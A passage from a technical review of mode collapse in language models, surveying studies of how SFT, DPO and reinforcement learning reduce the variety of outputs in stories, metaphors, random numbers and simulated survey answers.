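Researchers also disagree about whether the form of the KL penalty is to blame. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have overlooked alternatives to the standard form, which it describes as mode-seeking. GX-Chen and colleagues analysed a penalty with the two distributions swapped and found that tied answers still keep their starting proportions at the optimum. Dymetman recommends dropping the usual objective and training the model to cover the filtered model's answers directly.

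### How to tell these causes from typicality bias

Researchers could test these explanations by training several models from the same starting point and seeing which of the tied answers wins. Typicality bias should favour the answer that was most likely at the start. If noise in the reward model is the cause, the winner needn't be typical, and it should often change when researchers train a new reward model on fresh judgements. If the winner is whichever answer gains an early lead, it should sometimes change between runs that use the same reward model, as it seems to have done in the experiment with 1 and 2.

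Another test would compare many pairs of tied answers before and after training. With the base model as the starting point, the formula for the optimum predicts that the log odds between two tied answers change by

$$\frac{\alpha\log k+\varepsilon}{\beta}$$

where *k* is how many times as likely the first answer was at the start, α is the strength of the typicality bias and ε is the difference between the reward model's errors on the two answers. Typicality bias would show up as a change that grows with log *k*, and noise as scatter around that trend. An early lead could also produce a trend with log *k*, so researchers would need to check whether the odds keep shifting after the average reward has levelled off. To detect disagreement among raters, they would need to know who made each judgement and whether individual raters are consistent.

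Models from different companies mostly compare time to a river. If independent errors in their reward models were the main cause, the models should have settled on different metaphors. This is evidence against noise as the main cause in this case, unless the companies' training data share the same errors. But it doesn't show whether typicality bias or an early lead is responsible, because both favour an answer that was already common.

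The causes can also add up. With α at 0.1, a joke that is three times as typical gets a bonus of only 0.11 from raters, so an error of 0.3 in the reward model could outweigh it on a single prompt. Over thousands of prompts, though, random errors favour typical and untypical jokes about equally often, while the bias always favours the typical ones. A small β magnifies both the errors and the bias. The bias can give a typical joke its early lead, which sampling then increases.

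## At which stage of training does the variety disappear?

Most of the variety, at least in meaning, disappears during SFT, before any preference training. Preference training then removes much of what is left, and on some measures it reduces variety more than SFT does. The typicality theory can't directly explain the loss during SFT, because it blames a bias in raters' judgements, and the model hasn't yet been trained on those judgements.

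To find when variety is lost, researchers compare a finished model with checkpoints, which are copies of it saved earlier in training. This avoids most of the problems of comparing models with people.

### The first comparisons

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained models with SFT and with RLHF, then compared how varied their outputs were, including summaries, and how well they handled inputs unlike their training data. The RLHF models produced less varied outputs than the SFT models, and the researchers described the choice between methods as a trade-off between generalisation and diversity. But every model they compared had been through SFT, so the comparison doesn't show how much variety SFT itself had removed.

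O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured the effect of each training stage in a controlled setup. They separated variety in a model's next-token probabilities from variety in its finished texts, a distinction the wedding-party anecdote depends on. SFT and reward-based training affected the two kinds of variety differently. Karouzos and colleagues cite the study as attributing collapse in creative tasks to the reward-based stage.

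### Random numbers and games

A request for a random number is a clear case where all valid answers are equally good. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid replies from each model. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with Meta's own aligned version and with three aligned versions from successive stages of Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe that applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

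The base models' answers were fairly even. Their most common answer was 7, which the aligned models favoured much more strongly. By a standard measure, the aligned models' answers were at least roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base models' answers. The SFT version was the least skewed of the four, so the later stages increased the skew. The models with 70 billion parameters were more skewed than those with 8 billion.

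When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one reply, three of the four aligned 70B models spread their choices more evenly than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. Truly random lists of this kind most often contain three repeats, as the base models' lists did. The aligned models' lists most often contained none, which would happen by chance about once in 650 lists. Counting how often each number appears would not have revealed this problem.

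West and Potts also had the models play two games that reward unpredictability. In rock paper scissors, the opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and played the move that would beat the model's most likely one. In hide and seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70B models.

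| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| After SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| After DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |

SFT and DPO both made the models easier to beat, and the last stage changed little. In rock paper scissors, DPO accounts for two-thirds of the drop between the base model and the DPO model, but in hide and seek, SFT accounts for slightly more than half of the drop. Both games used the same checkpoints and the same kind of opponent, so even for one model, the stage that most reduces variety may depend on the task.

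For creative writing, West and Potts ran a small poetry contest with human judges. The base models wrote the most original poems in every case, while the aligned models seemed to give up originality for pleasantness. Originality in a single poem isn't the same as variety among repeated answers, though a model that always wrote the expected poem would do badly on both.

### Poems at each stage of Tulu 3

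Zhang and colleagues used the same family of 70B checkpoints to directly measure how much repeated answers vary. They had each checkpoint continue poems and computed the semantic diversity of the continuations.

| Checkpoint | Semantic diversity | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | 100% |
| After SFT | 20.8% | 46% |
| After DPO | 10.8% | 24% |

These figures are for direct prompting, where each request asks for one continuation. The same checkpoints give more varied poems when the request asks for several at once with probabilities. The model lost 34.6 points by the end of DPO, and 24.6 of them (71%) during SFT, before it had seen any preference judgements.

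This weakens the claim that typicality bias in preference data is the main cause of collapse. Even if the bias caused all the loss of variety during DPO, it would directly explain only 29% of the total loss in this test. Other causes, such as noisy rewards and disagreement among raters, must also account for some of that 29%.

The theory can be partly defended because preference data can affect SFT indirectly. Developers often use answers from preference-trained models as SFT examples, so a collapse in those models can carry over, as may have happened with text-davinci-002. People who write or select example answers might also favour familiar ones. The derivation of the sharpening exponent γ includes neither possibility, and the Tulu 3 figures can't show how much either contributed.

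The 71% also depends on measuring the loss in points. SFT cut diversity by 54% and DPO cut what remained by 48%, so their proportional effects were almost equal. Points show where most of the variety was lost, but proportions are a better guide to what DPO might do to a model that hadn't already lost variety.

### Three routes through Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison so far, with 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters and 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The checkpoints come from three lineages that share a base model:

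- The Think lineage learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. It goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The Instruct lineage goes through the same stages with different data and learns to answer directly.
- The RL-Zero lineage skips SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

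The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, average of 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
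| RL-Zero, stories | none | none | 0 | 100% |

On average, the Think lineage loses nearly all of its lost variety at SFT, while the Instruct lineage also loses a good deal at DPO. Both end up with about the same amount of variety. Since the two lineages go through the same kinds of training in the same order, Karouzos and colleagues argue that the training method alone can't determine where variety disappears. They point to the composition of the data instead.

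Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated all the example answers for Think's SFT stage. The Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. SFT trains a model to match the distribution of its examples, so SFT doesn't necessarily reduce variety. If the examples for a coffee-joke prompt contained five jokes in equal numbers, a model that matched them perfectly would produce all five equally often. But if the examples came from two similar models that always produce the police-report joke, the trained model would learn to produce only that joke. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers who care about variety to take examples from many models with different training.

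DPO has less effect on a model whose answers have already narrowed. They suggest that when a model's answers are all much alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a training pair are both typical of its output, so the contrast between them gives a weak training signal. If the model's answers still vary, DPO can sharply reduce the probability of the less favoured ones. DPO removed about 37% of Instruct's remaining diversity but only 10% of Think's, so Think's smaller loss isn't explained only by its having less diversity to begin with.

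This is a reasonable reading, but the comparison isn't a controlled test of the number of teachers. The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. The Think model had already lost 62% of its variety by then, and the second round of examples brought some back, so the −38 in the table combines a large loss and a partial recovery. The lineages also differ in their DPO data and in whether the examples include reasoning. Some of Instruct's preference pairs came from a GPT model's judgements, so Olmo 3 is not a clean test of bias in human raters either.

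The lineages differ much less on stories. Both lose about half of their variety or more at SFT and under a tenth at DPO. The broader Instruct examples recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity across the 15 tasks, but only 12% for stories. The tasks where DPO caused most of Instruct's loss were mainly summarising news, predicting code output, and some mathematics. A writer is therefore unlikely to get much more variety from the Instruct lineage, whatever its advantage on other tasks after SFT.

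The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct items in a set, is 6.9 for 16 stories from the base model. After SFT, it falls to 2.9 for Think and 3.2 for Instruct. By the end of training, it is 2.6 for both.

### Reinforcement learning on its own

The 93% for RL-Zero is very weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to variety in stories. RL-Zero's training had no reward for good stories and barely changed how the base model writes them, so it couldn't be expected to make them more alike. When GPT-4.1 mini compared stories from RL-Zero and the base model, it preferred RL-Zero's about half the time, as it would if nothing had changed. The finished Think and Instruct models each won 97% of such comparisons.

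The average also hides large differences between the RL-Zero versions on a set of open-ended instructions. The version trained for mathematics kept 97% of the base model's diversity, but the version trained with general rewards kept only 49%. The general-rewards version also gave better answers, beating the base model in 77% of comparisons. But better answers don't fully explain the loss of diversity, because the version rewarded for following formatting instructions kept only 55% and beat the base model just a third of the time.

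Reinforcement learning slightly increased variety on most tasks when it started from Think's DPO model. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that without a KL penalty the model could return to kinds of answer that earlier stages had suppressed. But in the Instruct lineage, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on a set of school mathematics problems. A loss is expected there because the model is rewarded for a correct answer, and one method of solving the problem is enough.

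### Hiding the reasoning steps

A Think model writes out its reasoning before every answer, which might itself make the answers alike. If the model always settles on the same plan for a story while reasoning, the stories will be similar even if it could otherwise produce more variety. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, which forced the model to answer at once. When the model did reason, they removed the reasoning before measuring, so both sets of scores describe only the final answers.

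When the model wrote stories without reasoning first, the average distance between their embeddings rose from 0.199 to 0.245. The base model scored 0.540, so this recovered about a seventh of the variety that post-training had removed. On contested questions about values, the score rose from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. The narrowness comes mostly from what the model has learned, rather than from its reasoning.

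In Karouzos and colleagues' own results, removing the reasoning brought back variety in summaries, although they say it never does. The finished Think model's variety score rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 on news articles. But the summaries got much worse. The judge preferred the model's news summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% of the time without it. Much of the recovered variety may therefore be differences between poor summaries. The experiment is also an imperfect test of what reasoning does, because the models had never been trained to answer with an empty reasoning section.

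### Themes, emotion and style

An average distance between embeddings doesn't show which features of the writing have become more alike. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked at three features of fiction in four checkpoints of a larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They cut off published stories at between 40% and 90% of their length and had each checkpoint write five continuations. Of the stories, 3,023 came from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish.

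To measure themes, they computed how far the meaning moves from each sentence to the next and how uneven these steps are. People tend to stay with a subject for a while and then jump. In the *New Yorker* continuations, unevenness was 8% below the human level in the base model, 15% below it after SFT and 22% below it after DPO, where it stayed. SFT and DPO contributed about equally to the decline. The model moved through its subjects more regularly but no more slowly.

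For emotion, a classifier gave each sentence a label.

| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model's writing was melodramatic, and post-training overcorrected it. The final model is closer than the base model to human writing on conflict and surprise, and about equally far from it on neutral sentences, so these figures don't support Li and colleagues' claim that the final model ended up further from human writing. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after SFT.

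Both measures describe a single story. A model could write evenly paced, emotionally muted stories that had nothing else in common, so a drop in either measure isn't mode collapse in the usual sense. The style results are closer to it. Li and colleagues used embeddings trained to represent how a text is written rather than what it is about, and measured the variance among five continuations of the same opening. Most of the drop in this variance came during preference training. It was still 83% of the base model's after SFT, but only 37% to 43% after DPO and reinforcement learning.

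The base model's styles varied six times as much from one story to the next as the human writers' did. SFT reduced this to 0.84 times the human level, and DPO to 0.49 times. The final model also wrote in nearly the same style whichever source it was continuing. In the human versions, sentences of conflict or surprise were more common in *The New Yorker* (41%) than in the other two collections (27% and 23%). In the final model's continuations, the three shares differed by about three percentage points at most. The *New Yorker* stories changed the most because their original style was furthest from the one the model settles on.

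Li and colleagues also compared base and aligned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. For all three models and every collection, the aligned versions' stories had less conflict and surprise, and their themes were more regular. Style narrowed less consistently. These comparisons include no intermediate checkpoints, so they can't show which stage of training was responsible. Li and colleagues also didn't ask readers whether the stories felt flatter.

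### Why the studies disagree about the stage

The next table shows, for each test, what share of the total loss of variety between the base model and the DPO model had already happened by the end of SFT. Using shares makes the tests comparable.

| Source | Model and task | What it measures | Share lost by the end of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | OLMo 32B, story continuations | Style, across stories | 94% |
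| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think, stories | Meaning, same prompt | 90% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Instruct, stories | Meaning, same prompt | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tulu 3 70B, poems | Meaning, same prompt | 71% |
| West and Potts | Tulu 3 70B, hide and seek | Score against a predictor | 55% |
| West and Potts | Tulu 3 70B, rock paper scissors | Score against a predictor | 33% |
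| Li and colleagues | OLMo 32B, story continuations | Style, same prompt | 27–30% |

The choice of measure seems to matter a great deal. SFT accounts for most of the loss when researchers compare the meanings of answers to one prompt, but for under a third when they compare styles. SFT may mainly narrow what a model writes about, while DPO mainly narrows how it writes. But the tasks also differ. A continuation has to follow from the 40% to 90% of a story that the model has already seen, which leaves less room for the content to vary. Comparing the meanings of the five continuations would help separate the two explanations.

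Some measures show almost no loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to measure whether sentences in matching positions agree or contradict each other. A score of 1 is neutral, and higher scores mean more contradiction. For stories, the base model scored 1.16, Think 1.12 and Instruct 1.02. These scores are compatible with a collapse onto one plot, because two stories with the same plot can still contradict each other on details such as the weather or the hero's age.

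Training data are another source of disagreement. Karouzos and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues, which found the steepest drop at DPO in narrative generation, and another by Guo and colleagues, which found that SFT had little effect on diversity. If the SFT examples in those studies were more varied than Olmo 3's, both results could be right.

Sampling settings can also change how much of the loss each stage appears to cause. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, while West and Potts used 1.0 for their games. Suppose a model has two ideas for a story, and the first token decides between them. The base model splits 70/30, the SFT model 95/5 and the DPO model 99/1. At a temperature of 1, two sampled stories use different ideas 42% of the time in the base model, 9.5% after SFT and 2% after DPO, so SFT accounts for 81% of the loss. At 0.6, the figures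 are 32%, 1.5% and 0.1%, and SFT's share rises to 96%. The lower temperature makes a moderately narrow model look fully collapsed, which leaves little variety for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues found that their settings lowered the base model's diversity by only 11% on average compared with its recommended settings, but they don't report the same check for the later checkpoints.

The largest uncertainty concerns the base model. Base models often ignore instructions, wander off the subject or become incoherent, and all of this counts as variety when measured with embeddings. Thennal D K and Hatzel left out the base version of OLMo 3 7B for this reason. Researchers also have to prompt base models differently. Li and colleagues gave their base model only the opening of the story, but gave the aligned checkpoints the same opening in a chat format with an instruction to continue. Zhang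 and colleagues note earlier evidence that chat formats restrict creativity. The drop in variety from the base model to the SFT model therefore includes the effect of the format, and some of the lost variety was failure to do the task.

The drop from SFT to DPO has neither problem, because both models follow instructions and take the same format. If a quarter of the base model's diversity in the poem test came from text that no reader would accept as a continuation, the usable variety at the start would be about 34% instead of 45.4%. SFT would then account for 57% of the loss and DPO for 43%. This would raise the limit on how much of the loss preference data can directly explain, but more than half would still come before preference training.

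## Was the preferred answer already there in the base model?

Models lose most of their variety in meaning during SFT. Either the example answers teach a model its preferred answers, or the base model already had them and SFT brings them out. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that the preferred answers come from pretraining. Their metaphor experiments partly support this, but also show that a base model's preferred answer depends heavily on the prompt.

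### Teaching the form of a metaphor

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 980 examples. Of these, 950 came from LIMA, a small collection of instructions and answers that contains no requests for metaphors. The other 30 were metaphors that Claude wrote in the form "X is a Y", included to teach the model what an answer should look like. None of them was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and the researchers also excluded images that might influence answers on those topics, such as rivers.

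They then asked the fine-tuned model for 100 metaphors on each topic. Time was most often a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. Hope had no strong favourite, though a compass was the most common. Averaged over the five topics, the leading image appeared in 39% of the answers. This was partly due to a sampling setting that left out the least likely tokens, and the average was 30% without it.

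The 30 metaphors can't have taught the model that time is a river. The result also doesn't depend on one sentence pattern. A version trained on "Like a Y, X is" most often produced similar metaphors, though they made up somewhat smaller shares of its answers.

### Adding one more metaphor

The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and trained again. When the metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image's share of the answers rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, which for time was a thief, the share reached only 1% to 12%. When it used food ("Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon"), the food image never appeared in the answers.

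The food metaphors still reduced the average share of the favourites from 39% to 32%. In a repeat that updated all of the model's weights (the main experiments trained only a small set of added ones), the favourite's share fell on all five topics, and the photograph's fell by 47 percentage points. So one odd example can make a model give its favourite less often, even if the model never repeats the example.

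Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a favourite but can't introduce one. Their own follow-up limits this claim, because the model began to compare time to a sandwich once they had put between five and seven copies of that metaphor into the training data.

Amplifying a favourite metaphor and introducing a new one may be the same process with different starting points. Adding one copy of the favourite raised its average share from 39% to 69%, which multiplies its odds by about 3.5. If every copy of any metaphor had the same effect, a metaphor that started at 1 in 2,000 would rise to about 1 in 570 after one copy and would probably not appear in 100 samples. Six copies would multiply its odds by about 1,800 and bring it to nearly half of the answers. Real training may not follow this rule exactly, but the rule reproduces the pattern without assuming that new metaphors are harder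 to learn.

This matters because commercial training sets are far larger than 980 examples and can repeat an idea many times. Fine-tuning may have introduced the preference for lighthouse keepers, who are rare in published fiction but appear in thousands of post-training stories. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also finds that SFT has no built-in tendency to collapse. Depending on the model and the data, a fine-tuned model can be more or less varied than its examples, and further training brings its variety closer to theirs in either case. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied SFT data would solve the problem, but they changed only a few examples at a time and acknowledge that they didn't test broad changes.

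### Prompting a base model

If the favourites come from pretraining, a base model should produce them without fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. In the simplest version of the prompt, the model had to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Another version put three well-known metaphors, such as life as a journey, before this text. A third began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot might.

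Plain completion gave varied answers. They described time as anything from a rubber band to a worm, and nostalgia as "the smell of vanilla when you enter the kitchen of a grandmother" or "a form of schizophrenia". With the chatbot's opening, the answers from all three models converged, most strongly for time. The table shows the most common image for each topic and its share of 100 answers.

| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
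|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| Olmo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

Llama's 87% is close to the 85% that Schaeffer and colleagues found among aligned models' single metaphors for time. Four words at the start of a prompt can therefore produce about as much convergence on this topic as full post-training. Convergence is weaker on the other topics. In Qwen3, for example, the most common image for nostalgia accounts for fewer than one answer in six.

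The contrast with plain completion is harder to measure than the table suggests. Many plain completions don't have the form "a Y", so the program that extracted the images often failed on them. The researchers also compared embeddings, and in all three models the answers were most similar with the chatbot's opening. But answers that share a sentence pattern will have more similar embeddings even if their ideas differ.

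A cheerful offer of help may also signal that something conventional will follow, as the tests with example metaphors suggest. After three stock metaphors, such as love as a drug, 82% of the answers compared time to a river and 17% to a thief. After three less conventional but sensible ones, the river fell to 27% and the thief to 2%, and the remaining answers used 26 different images. Examples about nature shifted the answers on all the topics towards seeds, mist and fog. So the base model favours the river when the surrounding text looks like a list of clichés or a chatbot's reply, but not in general.

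The models may also have learned to link helpful openings with river metaphors from chatbot text. Recent pretraining data probably include a lot of text that aligned models wrote, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converges with less prompting because it was trained on more assistant-style text. If so, some of the convergence in today's base models began as mode collapse in earlier aligned models. The results with stock metaphors weaken this explanation, since those prompts contained no chatbot phrases, but they don't rule it out.

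### The effect of the chat template

Aligned models normally receive requests inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. If a polite opening can narrow a base model's answers, these markers might also narrow an aligned model's. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five aligned models the same instructions with and without the template on nine tasks, including three kinds of story completion. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons, including every story comparison, where semantic diversity was 18% to 122% higher.

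The chat template's exact markers matter less than its dialogue format. Yun and colleagues replaced the markers with meaningless ones, and then with the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both changes restored some variety, but much less than removing the dialogue format did. The template also made next-token probabilities more concentrated, especially early in the reply. It had a similar effect at every size of Qwen3 they tested.

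In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 14 models. With the template, the models mostly described time as a river or a weaver, but without it they also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. Kwon and Zou show this on a two-dimensional map and don't count how often each metaphor appears, so the result has the same weakness as the original map in *Artificial Hivemind*.

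Another experiment by Yun and colleagues suggests that the markers themselves don't cause the collapse. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same examples twice, once with the template and once with bare instructions.

| Training format | Format when writing | Stories from Reddit prompts | Five-sentence stories | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
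| Template | Bare instruction | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Bare instruction | Bare instruction | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Yun and colleagues describe the two versions without a template as about equally varied, which is true for the Reddit prompts. On the two tasks with shorter stories, though, the model that never saw a template was only slightly more varied than the one that always used it, so most of the gain in variety on those tasks came from the mismatch between training and use. The template's markers seem to cue whatever behaviour the model learned alongside them, and a bare instruction can do the same if that is what the model trained on.

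Removing the cue also weakens the model's learned ability to follow instructions. When the model trained with the template received bare instructions instead, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Some of the extra variety is therefore probably failure to follow the prompt.

The format doesn't explain the whole gap between base and aligned models either. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared five base models with their aligned versions on 53 Reddit story prompts. Every model received the first 20 tokens of a story by a person, which kept the base models on task. The aligned models wrote less varied stories than their base models even when both had the same plain prompt, so post-training had changed what they write even without the template. Adding the template usually reduced the variety further.

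### What this means for typicality bias

The metaphor experiments broadly agree with Zhang and colleagues' prediction that the base model's favourite will come to dominate. The fine-tuned model's favourites were images that also come readily to a base model, and a single extra example helped an image more if the image was already common. But rater bias isn't needed to explain these results. The river reached 87% in a base model with no post-training, and preference judgements played only a marginal part in the fine-tuning experiments, through a reward model that helped choose which checkpoint to keep. Preference training could sharpen the river's distribution very little further. It could have more effect on a topic like hope, where no image had much more than a third of the answers.

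The favourites also change after the fine-tuning on form alone, for every subject except time and doubt. Under the chatbot's opening, base Llama 3.1 most often compared nostalgia to a time machine, language to a bridge and hope to a light. After the fine-tuning, the favourites were a photograph, a map and a compass. Sharpening can't easily explain this, because it reorders equally likely ideas only when some can be worded in more ways than others.

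Olmo 3 7B is another example. Its base version compared time to a thief 85% of the time, but Fortier and colleagues print one sample answer from each of its SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, and all three describe a river. Three answers are weak evidence, but if these checkpoints still chose the thief 85% of the time, all three answers would leave it out only about once in 300 tries.

A possible reason is that the base model has no single distribution to sharpen. In the formula, its probability for an answer depends on the prompt, and small changes of wording can make a different answer the most likely. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied this with 15 tasks such as picking a random digit or rolling a die. They began the model's reply in 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to pirate talk, and drew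 2,000 answers for each. In the base models, the most common number varied with the opening. After SFT, all 100 openings gave nearly the same distribution, which closely resembled the base model's distribution for one of the openings. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated probability on the numbers that were already most likely in this distribution.

On this account, SFT selects one of the base model's many habits and applies it everywhere, and preference training strengthens it. Consistent with this, Fortier and colleagues compared checkpoints and found that the prompts with the most uniform answers after SFT nearly always had the most uniform answers at the end of training. Typicality bias could contribute to the strengthening, but it would be sharpening a distribution that SFT had already chosen.

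The evidence for the selection step is weaker than it looks. Samanta and colleagues picked the matching distribution afterwards, as the closest of 100 candidates, and a fairly close match is likely among that many. They can't yet predict which distribution SFT will select. They also tried one-word metaphors about time, but couldn't identify a matching distribution in the base model using their 100 openings.

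It is also unclear why a base model favours certain images. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues report that an image's frequency in pretraining data doesn't by itself predict convergence. As with the name Elias, this doesn't contradict the formula, which doesn't depend on word counts. It is harder to reconcile with the psychological half of the theory, which says that raters like what they have seen often. If the images a model favours aren't the most common in text, they may not be the most familiar to raters either.

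All the fine-tuning experiments used one base model with 8 billion parameters, and the base-model tests used three models of about that size. The five topics are abstract nouns, for which English has many stock comparisons, and a few words are enough to fix a metaphor's image. A story involves many more choices, and Fortier and colleagues didn't test whether "Sure! Happy to help." would also narrow a base model's stories.

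## What goes wrong when models simulate people?

In social simulation, the proportions of answers matter, whereas a reader can enjoy a river metaphor without caring how many other people would have chosen it. If 60% of the public supports a new tax and 40% opposes it, either answer is plausible from any one simulated person. But if 90 out of 100 simulated people support the tax, the simulation is wrong, even if each person's answer is believable.

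Suppose a base model has learned the 60/40 split exactly. The two answers are equally good as replies from a member of the public, so sharpening acts on them as it does on tied jokes. At γ = 5, 0.6 becomes 0.078 and 0.4 becomes 0.010, which rescale to a split of about 88/12. At γ = 10, the split is about 98/2, so the model simulates a divided public as almost unanimous.

The formula suits multiple-choice surveys better than jokes. An answer can be a single letter, so it has only one wording, and the length correction that shrinks the exponent for long texts makes no difference. With the α of 0.57 estimated from HelpSteer and a β of 0.1, γ would be 6.7, enough to turn a 60/40 split into 94/6. This is only a rough guide because the HelpSteer raters judged much longer answers and may not care how typical a single letter is.

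### Variation, averages and group differences

A simulated survey can have too little variation within a group, the wrong average, or the wrong differences between groups. Sharpening reduces variation within a group unless the answers start out equally likely. Its effect on averages and group differences depends on whether the groups favour the same answer. The table shows two examples, each with two groups of equal size and a γ of 5.

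| Share answering yes | Group A | Group B | Difference | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that disagree | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |
| The same after sharpening | 88.4% | 11.6% | 76.7 points | 50% |
| Groups that agree | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 70% |
| The same after sharpening | 88.4% | 99.9% | 11.5 points | 94.1% |

When the groups disagree, sharpening nearly quadruples the difference between them and makes each look like a caricature. But the national share is still exactly right, so a researcher who checked only that figure would find nothing wrong. When the groups agree, sharpening almost halves the difference and makes the national share far too high.

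With two options, sharpening can't make a group favour an answer that was less likely under the base model, but it can magnify a small error. If the true split is 55/45 and the base model has learned 48/52, a γ of 10 produces 31/69, so post-training increases the error in the average from 7 points to 24. Sharpening can therefore explain why an average is so far off, but not why the base model favoured the wrong answer. Similarly, it can exaggerate stereotypes that are already in the base model, but not create them.

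### Early experiments

The first attempts to replace research participants with models were encouraging. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), Horton found in 2023 that a model's answers broadly reproduced results from behavioural economics, including dictator games, in which one player decides how to share money with another. That year, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, then a base model, the backgrounds of real people from an American election survey. The simulated answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94.

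These results concern averages and associations, which can be right even when variation is missing. Party membership nearly determines how most Americans vote, so a model that gave every Republican the same answer could still produce a high correlation. Later work on economic behaviour was less favourable. The title of a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), calls simulated responses "weak proxies" for economic preferences across 74 countries.

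In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) repeated 14 psychology studies with text-davinci-003 in place of people. The studies came from Many Labs 2, a large project that had rerun published experiments with human participants. In six of the 14, the model gave almost the same answer every time, as if a question of opinion had a correct answer. Most of these answers stayed the same when the researchers changed the order of the options. An experiment needs variation among its participants to show whether a treatment had an effect, so the researchers could analyse only the other eight studies. The model reproduced the original result in three of them.

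Park and colleagues also found that simulated conservatives and simulated liberals both gave right-leaning answers to questions about moral values. This is a different kind of error because the liberals' average answer is wrong, and sharpening could cause that only if the model already leaned right. The study tested text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF, but not its base model, so it can't show where either error came from.

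*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) was an early study showing that a persona could also have little effect on a model's stories. It collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, using prompts that specified some or all of an imagined author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, kept returning to the same topics and to names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary, whoever the author was meant to be. The software used to identify topics found no clear topic in most of the two older models' stories, which could reflect either variety or a lack of coherence. Hamilton attributed the newest model's repetition to too much alignment, but the study did not compare its stories with those of a base model or human writers. It is now mainly of historical interest, as an early warning to social scientists that a persona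 in the prompt may change very little.

### Noise and individuality

A simulated population can also vary in the wrong way. If a hundred people each have a firm opinion, they differ from one another, but each gives the same answer when asked again. A model sampled at a high temperature might produce the same overall mix of answers by giving every simulated person a random opinion each time. The totals would look right, but the simulated people would not have stable opinions.

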